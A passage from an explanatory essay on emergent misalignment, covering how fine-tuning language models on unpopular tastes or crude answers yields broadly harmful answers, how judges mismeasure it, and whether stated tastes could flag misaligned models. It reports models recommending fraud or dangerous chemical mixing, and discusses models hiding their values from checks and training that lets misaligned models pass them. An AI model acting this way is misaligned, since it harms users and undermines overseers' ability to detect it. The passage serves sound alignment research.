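For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues extracted the direction in its internal activity that separates misaligned answers from others. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the Qwen model, the directions for bad medical advice and for unpopular tastes had an average similarity of 0.80. Training a model to state unpopular tastes, such as a liking for bad music, therefore seems to change it in much the same way as training it to give dangerous medical advice.

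But the similarity disappeared when the same tastes were written as computer code. In this version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite music, and the function returns the sentence about recorder solos. The similarity to the direction for medical advice fell to −0.12. Changing the format of the tested datasets also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

If unpopular tastes were simply entangled with bad morals, the sentence about recorders should have much the same effect in either format. The character explanation fits a little better, since a string in a program is weaker evidence about the speaker than a direct answer. But the format could also matter because code is less similar to the test questions, so what the model learns from it may not carry over to them.

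### Unpopular answers counted as harmful

The misalignment may also be partly a measurement error. A model trained to prefer unpopular things might give unpopular answers to every question, and a judge might mistake some of them for harmful ones. For example, a model that says it would use a wish to abolish music festivals has given an unpopular answer but hasn't threatened anybody.

The study of profanity shows that judges make such mistakes. The judge marked down answers that contained swearing but were otherwise fine, and telling it to ignore swearing reduced this bias but did not remove it. The author read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found few that were clearly malicious, though the model without the training on swearing had produced none.

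The reported rates also depend on the judge and on how borderline scores are treated. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different borderline rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. The control dataset of popular tastes doesn't remove this problem, because a model trained on it would presumably give popular answers, which a biased judge would score too favourably.

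That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In a related experiment, a model trained on harmless but crude answers encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products, which is dangerous whatever anyone's opinions are.

### Crude answers and odd ones

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) describes an experiment that took an afternoon. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 200 answers that were correct but concerned excrement. For instance, the model learned to say "dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement. Claude wrote the answers, and a separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. The fine-tuned model rarely gave harmful answers, but it gave them much more often than the original model, and more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

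Taste may therefore be irrelevant, and any sufficiently odd training data may weaken a model's earlier safety training. Bostock's control did not rule this out. Loss measures how improbable the training text is under the model, and it started at about 6 for the crude answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones. If these are averages per token (a word or part of a word), the model initially gave a typical token of the crude answers a probability of about e^(−6), or 0.25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the ordinary ones. It therefore had to change more to learn the crude answers.

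A later experiment, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, makes it less likely that oddness alone explains the misalignment. It rewrote the crude answers in mystical language, so that the excrement on the pavement became the same awareness as the person walking past. The model assigned these answers even lower probability, with a starting loss of about 7, yet training on them did not produce the same level of misalignment. The mystical answers are strange, but they suggest a sincere and gentle speaker.

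Gupta and colleagues nevertheless treat both Woodruff's and Bostock's data as harmless changes of subject that can weaken a model's safety training. They also repeated Bostock's experiment on Llama 3.1-8B and found that 4.52 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They recommend using such rates as a baseline, so that researchers don't attribute every increase in bad answers to a new character or motive. The advice is sensible, but a baseline should come from data that doesn't suggest bad character, and neither dataset clearly meets that condition.

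### An experiment to separate the explanations

Readers of Woodruff's note proposed several tests. Researchers could combine them by fine-tuning copies of the same model on equal-sized datasets, changing one thing at a time. The table shows where each explanation predicts an increase in harmful answers. Funeral doom is a slow, bleak kind of heavy metal that few people outside its own forums like.

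| Training data | A character who flouts norms | Entangled standards | Oddness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes, stated bluntly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same tastes, admitted with embarrassment | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Praise of funeral doom on a doom-metal forum | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |
| Praise of chart pop on the same forum | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Mystical answers to ordinary questions | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

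Embarrassment matters because someone who wants to provoke people would rarely show it. In the example with three characters, suppose a sincere eccentric would sound embarrassed half the time and a provocateur one time in 50. A single embarrassed answer would then favour the eccentric by 25 to 1, on top of the initial 3 to 1, and harmful answers should almost disappear. Woodruff's mildly stated tastes still caused misalignment, which is slight evidence against the character explanation, but a person can state a provocative opinion mildly without being embarrassed by it.

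To rule out errors by the judge, human raters who do not know how each model was trained should read the answers and mark harm and unpopularity separately. The questions should include some where the unpopular answer is less harmful than the popular one. For example, when someone asked Claude for unpopular opinions it considered sound, it criticised the advice to "follow your passion" in choosing a career. A model that has only become more likely to give unpopular opinions should go on criticising this advice, while one that has become harmful might start to recommend it. If the apparent harm came only from the judge's mistakes, the raters would find no more harm in the models trained on unpopular tastes than in the model trained on popular ones.

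More than one explanation could be right. A model might infer a bad character from blunt statements of taste and also represent aesthetic and moral disapproval in similar ways, which would make that inference easier.

### Why the general change is easier to learn

It seems wasteful for a model to change its whole outlook when its training examples concern only music. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens with harmful data. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit that data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, which they call the narrow solution, or by learning to give bad answers in general.

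Researchers found that models can learn the narrow solution but don't normally do so. The general solution achieved a lower loss on the training data and was less affected by small random changes to the model. It also had more influence on how the model predicts text like that in its original training, presumably because the distinction was already useful for predicting that text. For example, a character in a novel who gives malicious medical advice is likely to behave badly in other chapters too.

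To get the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(new, old) = Σ new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose the original model answers a question about money harmlessly 99 per cent of the time and harmfully 1 per cent. The divergence is about 0.31 if training raises the harmful share to 16 per cent, but only about 0.004 if training raises it to 2 per cent. A penalty on this divergence for subjects outside medicine therefore discourages the general solution without penalising changes to the model's medical answers.

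Soligo and colleagues' explanation would extend naturally to taste, because "prefer what people reject" is a simpler rule than "prefer what people reject, but only in music, architecture and atmospheres". But they worked with harmful datasets, and nobody seems to have shown that a narrow change of taste is harder to learn than a broad one.

Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets lead to the same general solution. Soligo and colleagues report that models misaligned by different datasets converge on the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found this for datasets in the form of advice or conversation but not for code. When they took the direction they had found for insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model's misaligned answers rose from about 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist's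 unreviewed follow-up to the study of profanity, also reports more than one cluster. There may be several general ways for a model to go wrong, and a given taste may lead to one and not another.

### Tastes as a check on values

If misaligned models tend to have unpopular tastes, developers could ask each new model about its favourite music and art and look more closely at any that give strange answers. This would take almost no effort. It might also expose a model that hides its values when asked directly whether it is misaligned, because the link between taste and alignment is less obvious. But direct questions can work too. For example, the model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100.

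Checking for strange tastes to find misaligned models would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 100 models in 10,000 are misaligned, and 80 per cent of those have strange tastes, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. The check would flag 80 misaligned models and 495 harmless ones, so about one flagged model in seven would be misaligned. That would still help in deciding which models to examine further, but it would be a poor reason to reject one, because eccentric taste is not a fault and many kind people have it.

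A clean result would reassure developers only if they had not trained the model to give it. A company could teach a model to say it has no favourites, or it likes sunsets and Mozart, and the check would pass all 100 misaligned models. Woodruff observed, among other things, that misaligned models were more willing to state preferences, and developers could easily train this willingness away without changing anything else.

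Training may already shape how models answer questions about their own states. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. He adds that nobody knows exactly what happened and that Anthropic is investigating. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly asked researchers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. It would be worth checking what models say about their tastes in the same way.

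The same system card contains one of the few published measurements close to taste. Mythos 5 preferred creative and narrative tasks more strongly than Opus 4.8 did. This difference between two models from the same company suggests that a check could not treat one fixed set of tastes as normal. *Model Welfare*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's stated preferences correlated with readings from emotion probes, which are simple tools for detecting emotion concepts in a model's internal activity. Those preferences were also harder to shift by nudging than before. This is some evidence that the stated preferences were not just scripted, though they were preferences about tasks rather than works of art.

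Studies of other preferences show that models can be very consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven recent models to choose between pairs of religions, animals, countries and policies. It fitted a score to each option, much as a reward model does, and the scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices it had held back. Taste in art might be as stable, but none of these subjects is aesthetic.

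The consistency may also depend on how researchers ask. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which the apparent coherence of models' values varied strongly with the method of questioning. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) notes that giving a model a persona can substantially change the preferences it expresses. *Understanding Machine Taste* (2026), which compares models' judgements of Korean pop music, lists earlier findings that models favour options because of their position or presentation. A check on taste would therefore have to vary the wording, shuffle the options and run without a persona. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses several wordings for its questions about activities and tells the model not to answer at random.

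Even a stable taste is useful as a check only if it predicts behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that five leading models gave donation advice that matched their stated preferences, and refused such requests more often for recipients they liked less, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences. But on a question-answering test, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no significant difference. On complex tasks, the preferences made no detectable difference. *Value Leakage*, by contrast, reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money.

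*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that preferences measured with standard questionnaires do not carry over directly to games in which a model has to weigh several aims at once. So a model's stated taste is probably better evidence of what it will recommend than of how hard it will work or what it will do under pressure. Recommendations matter, since much of what the misaligned models did was give bad advice, but developers who most fear sabotage would learn little from a model's stated tastes.

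### Changing a taste without changing the rest

The main consequence for designers is that changing a model's taste may also change its other values. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to champion neglected music might fine-tune it on enthusiastic statements about out-of-tune recorders, and then find that it occasionally recommends fraud. Helliwell would limit a system's freedom of taste where an aesthetic choice has moral consequences. Her limit would not prevent this outcome, because a liking for recorders has no moral consequences in itself.

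The risk depends on how designers introduce the taste. All these experiments trained a language model to speak as someone with that taste. Adding a separate filter that selects strange melodies should not have this effect, because it leaves the language model unchanged. Training an image generator to make ugly pictures may not have this effect either, because the generator doesn't answer questions as a character, but none of these studies tested that.

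If the taste has to be part of the model's own character, designers could add Soligo and colleagues' penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. They could also write training examples that show who is speaking and why. Training on insecure code was harmless when the user in the examples had asked for the code for teaching, so training on an unpopular taste may be harmless when the user has asked for a defence of something unpopular. However, explanation alone was not enough in Woodruff's longer answers.

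Repairing the model afterwards is less certain. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an apparently quick recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. With answers of similar length, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A repair might also remove the unusual taste the designers wanted, if the harmless examples included ordinary opinions about art.

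Designers who train a model on taste should therefore test its behavior before and after training, with open-ended questions as well as routine tasks. They should also compare it with a copy trained the same way on popular tastes. A safety review of the training data isn't enough, because even a reviewer who read every sentence about recorder solos would find nothing to remove.
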